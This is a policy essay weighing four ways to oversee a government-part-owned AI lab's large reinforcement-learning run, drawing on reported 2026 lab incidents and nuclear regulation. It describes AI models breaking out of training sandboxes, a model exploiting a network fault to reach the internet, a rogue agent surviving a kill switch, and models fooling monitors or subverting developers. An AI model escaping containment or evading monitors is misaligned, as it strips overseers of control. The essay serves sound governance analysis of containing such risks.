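Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a lab to get a regulator's permission before it trains a dangerous model. A plan for regulating a government-backed lab must therefore draw partly on what labs have learned from their own safety work and partly on analogy with nuclear sites.

To compare the options, suppose the government owns 10% of a private lab called Northgate, and the defence ministry has hired it to build a cyber-defence model. A small version of the model broke into 6 of 20 well-protected test networks without human help. Northgate now wants to train a much larger version by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards success. The ministry wants the model by spring, but some of Northgate's engineers fear the larger version could break out of the computers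 it trains on.

OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests had suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI made these decisions itself and didn't need a regulator's approval to resume.

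### A safety case for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

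卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing)'s *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines in detail. The safety case covers what the training rewards, how the lab contains the model and how it monitors the model's actions. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

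Northgate's safety case would have to show that the model is unlikely to escape unnoticed. The basic calculation is

*P*(unnoticed escape) = *P*(breach) × *P*(monitors miss it, given a breach)

If the chance of a breach is 1% and the monitors miss 5% of breaches, the chance of an undetected breach is 1 in 2,000 (both percentages are invented). But a model capable enough to break out may also be good at fooling the monitors. If the monitors miss half of such breaches, the chance is 1 in 200. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when one earthquake can disable both a pump and its backup, but a model might also actively search for weaknesses in the monitoring.

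OpenAI's later experience suggests that a lab can work this way. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. On 20 September, a model in training had exploited a network fault to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and it now has a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. Help Net Security reported that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

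These figures come from OpenAI, and they don't show whether its safety cases are sound. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until autumn 2026, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. An outside inspector would therefore want to watch the lab test its kill switch.

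### Four designs for one lab

The government could choose among four designs for overseeing Northgate's run:

| Design | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop the run | Who can overrule | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal regulator | A safety office in the lab or the ministry | The safety office | The chief executive or the defence minister | Usually nothing unless there is an accident |
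| Advisory board | Board members with security clearance | Northgate or the ministry | Northgate or the ministry can ignore the advice | The advice and the minister's reply, without secret details |
| External licence | Inspectors with security clearance | The regulator | The cabinet, by a published order that expires | The decision, the main reasons and any override |
| Hosted evaluators | Outside experts, as far as their contract allows | Northgate | Northgate can ignore the findings | A report, after redactions |

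**Internal regulator.** Northgate's safety office could see all the test results and halt the run within minutes. But it answers to a chief executive who wants to keep the defence contract. A safety office in the ministry would answer to the minister who ordered the model. Either boss could overrule their safety office in private.

OpenAI's record before the Hugging Face attack is direct evidence of this weakness. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI said it took security concerns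 seriously but needed to move faster. Its September guidelines give senior leaders vetoes, which should make such warnings harder to ignore, but those leaders still work for the company.

**Advisory board.** Suppose a board of outside experts advises Northgate to delay the run until it has better containment. The board publishes its advice, leaving out the hacking methods, and the minister has to reply in public. The run can still go ahead, just as the US Energy Secretary can reject the advice of the board that oversees nuclear weapons sites. Publication makes the advice more awkward to ignore, but voters can't judge who is right if the most important test results are secret.

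The board would also have to finish its work in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework on this point. The framework would require CAISI, a government testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

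An external regulator would first check Northgate's staff, finances and security before licensing it as an organisation. The regulator would then set hold points, such as the start of any large training run and the first use of the model outside its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains. Northgate would submit a safety case at each hold point. Inspectors could repeat the break-in tests and refuse permission to continue until, for example, Northgate had disconnected the training computers completely from the internet.

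The cabinet could overrule the regulator by a written order that expired after 60 days unless parliament renewed it. The public would then know who had accepted the risk, as it did at Chalk River.

The licence would need an exception for military secrets. But an exception for design, like the British one for warheads, would exempt much of the hazard, because a large part of the danger from an AI model comes from the abilities it gains in training. The ministry could instead keep its targets and operational plans secret while giving inspectors full access to the model, its training and its security.

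Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a proposed US law on 30 November 2026. It would require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, and it would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Government agencies or licensed private bodies would do the testing. The government could block training as well as release if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Congressman Greg Casar thinks the proposal is too weak and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

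OpenAI also supports compulsory rules in principle. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for national safety requirements based on what models can do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs should have to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. But they left open how to enforce the thresholds and what role governments should have, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. For a state-backed lab, the most important detail is who enforces the thresholds.

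**Hosted evaluators.** OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it to try.
- It has not tried during internal use.
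- Its developers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

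Evaluators like these might find that Northgate's monitors miss a third of simulated escapes. Northgate could still start the run, and the evaluators' report might not appear until the run had finished. The defence contract could also bar evaluators without security clearance from seeing the military version.

A lab that chooses its own evaluators can pick lenient ones. Anthropic has proposed that labs hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the proposal, a system would rate and assign evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". An evaluator that depends on the lab for its next contract isn't fully independent, so a regulator would do better to collect a fee from every lab and pay the evaluators itself.

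Of these designs, only the external licence lets someone outside both Northgate and the ministry stop the run. A licensing regulator would still need a safety office in the lab that could act within seconds, and the regulator could use evaluators' findings as evidence.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Robinson argued that AI labs have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation and should learn from safety experts in those fields. Parts of nuclear practice do seem to suit AI, but some have more evidence behind them than others:

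| Nuclear practice | Evidence from AI | What still rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | OpenAI says it now writes them | Whether they prevent accidents |
| Power to stop work | OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days | Whether a lab and its ministry would obey an outside order |
| Inspectors with security clearance | Outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI | Whether inspectors could work freely on a secret military model |
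| Separation of shareholder and regulator | None yet from the American stakes, which are only proposals | Whether separation would protect safety decisions |

The comparison with nuclear reactors is weakest on location. A nuclear accident can spread contamination widely, but the reactor stays where it is. An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Ordering Northgate to stop work would have no effect on a stolen copy. A licence would therefore have to cover every data centre Northgate uses and require strong protection against theft before training starts.

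Inspectors would also have few agreed standards to apply. Nuclear regulators can compare a worker's radiation dose with a legal limit. By contrast, the debate about safety cases for frontier AI is "nascent", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

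OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*. A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score is better.

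OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. For Northgate, an inspector would learn more about the immediate danger from the break-in tests.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. If Northgate had to apply for a new licence each time it altered its model, the regulator would soon have a backlog. A better arrangement is to license the organisation for several years and approve each major training run separately, much as ONR sets hold points under a site licence. For changes between approvals, a useful rule in OpenAI's guidelines is that the company should be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety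 case, such as a new security flaw.

### Should the government run the project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to be militarily decisive, and argued that private start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies and should not control it alone. He therefore predicted, and largely supported, a US government project with a clear chain of command, possibly run through contracts like those between the Pentagon and aircraft makers.

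Later evidence supports his concern about security. DT Next reports that independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages. But state control alone would not fix such flaws, and a chain of command makes self-regulation dangerous.

Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and milder forms of control such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, which would weaken competition and threaten free speech. He relies mainly on the history of earlier technologies, and compares advanced AI with communications technology, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks of it as a weapon.

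Thierer's argument is much weaker against outside licensing than against state ownership, because he accepts that "generally applicable regulations" can address concerns about AI. He might well object to a strict licence, but a rule covering both government and private labs would at least not favour a state-backed company.

The essay *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will gain influence over labs gradually, through many policies, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. It rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project as unrealistic, partly because the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding. Events in 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's, since the government used contracts, export controls and voluntary agreements without taking over a lab. A safety law that applied only to labs with majority state ownership would therefore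 not cover Northgate, even though the defence ministry might have great influence over its work.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) asks whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project could pool resources, reduce racing between Western labs and give spies fewer targets, but it would concentrate power and might prompt China to speed up. According to Forethought, which published the essay, Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising would do more harm than good because of the concentration of power, though they are very uncertain. They favour work that would help whether there is one project or several. A licence that applies to every developer, regardless of its owner, would help in either case.

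Other proposals would give outsiders more control over a state project. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests that Congress should have to approve major government uses of AI, roughly as the Senate approves senior officials. The reasoning is that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values and interests, which AI systems that replaced them might lack. In Northgate's case, this vote would come only when the ministry wanted to use the model, so it would not reduce the danger during training.

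Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments. One model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments set up together and that treated its technology as commercial infrastructure. The partners could inspect one another, but an independent regulator would still be useful because all of them would want the project to succeed.

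### The state as shareholder, customer and regulator

If the regulator delays Northgate's run, the government's 10% stake may lose value. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a government can't credibly act as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without clearly separating those roles. Kalash also warns that a company might offer the state a small stake as "political insurance" against tough rules.

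Kalash proposes putting the government's shares in a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights. The fund could not be part of a ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. It would either take no board seats or fill them with independent trustees who have a narrow financial role. General laws would set safety rules, and the company would get no special treatment in public contracts and no automatic rescue if it failed.

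These rules would prevent the minister who holds the shares from also deciding whether Northgate's run is safe. Some conflict of interest would remain, because the government would still own the shares.

The defence contract may be a bigger problem than the financial interest the government gets from a small passive stake, because the contract gives a powerful ministry a deadline. The AI regulator should therefore be independent of the defence ministry as well as of the fund. It should have its own budget, and ministers should be able to remove its head only for serious misconduct. This advice is based on experience with nuclear regulators and reasoning about incentives.

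### Delay, leaks, experts and duplication

Critics of outside regulation can argue that a foreign rival will keep training its models while inspectors read Northgate's safety case. If Northgate is six months ahead and a review takes 90 days, the rival could close half the gap. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board said in 1998 that regulatory delays could block upgrades that nuclear sites needed for safety.

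Much of the review could take place while Northgate prepares its computers and data. Leading labs have also accepted delays of several weeks. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research to improve later ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

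OpenAI said that its own pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards. A law could solve this problem among American labs but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei proposes preserving the American lead by stopping exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That might leave enough time for reviews, but nobody can be sure how quickly China would find substitutes. In an emergency, the cabinet could still use its published override.

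The risk of leaks grows with each person who sees the model. Northgate could reduce it by requiring inspectors to work on the lab's computers and barring them from copying the weights or taking secret results away. A statute could also protect employees by giving inspectors clear legal access and specifying in advance what staff may show them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The researchers said they had acted within their roles. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns and cited a "significant breach of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

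Finding enough experts should be difficult but possible, because there are few labs to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessors might be faster than a new private industry. Apollo's pilot amounts to two person-years of work (six people for four months). If five labs each made three major training runs a year, and each run needed that much work, a regulator would need about 30 assessors. This is a rough guess, but a national government could manage that number. Matching the labs' salaries would be harder. Some assessors would be former lab employees, so the regulator would need rules to stop them from judging their old colleagues' work.

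Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic negotiating their releases with many US agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. A new regulator would add to the confusion if the defence ministry and the other agencies kept all their own checks. The law should give one regulator the final decision on whether training is safe, and the ministry should rely on that decision instead of repeating the review. GAO's estimates for the US Department of Energy's science laboratories support this, since outside regulation saved money only if the department reduced its own supervision.
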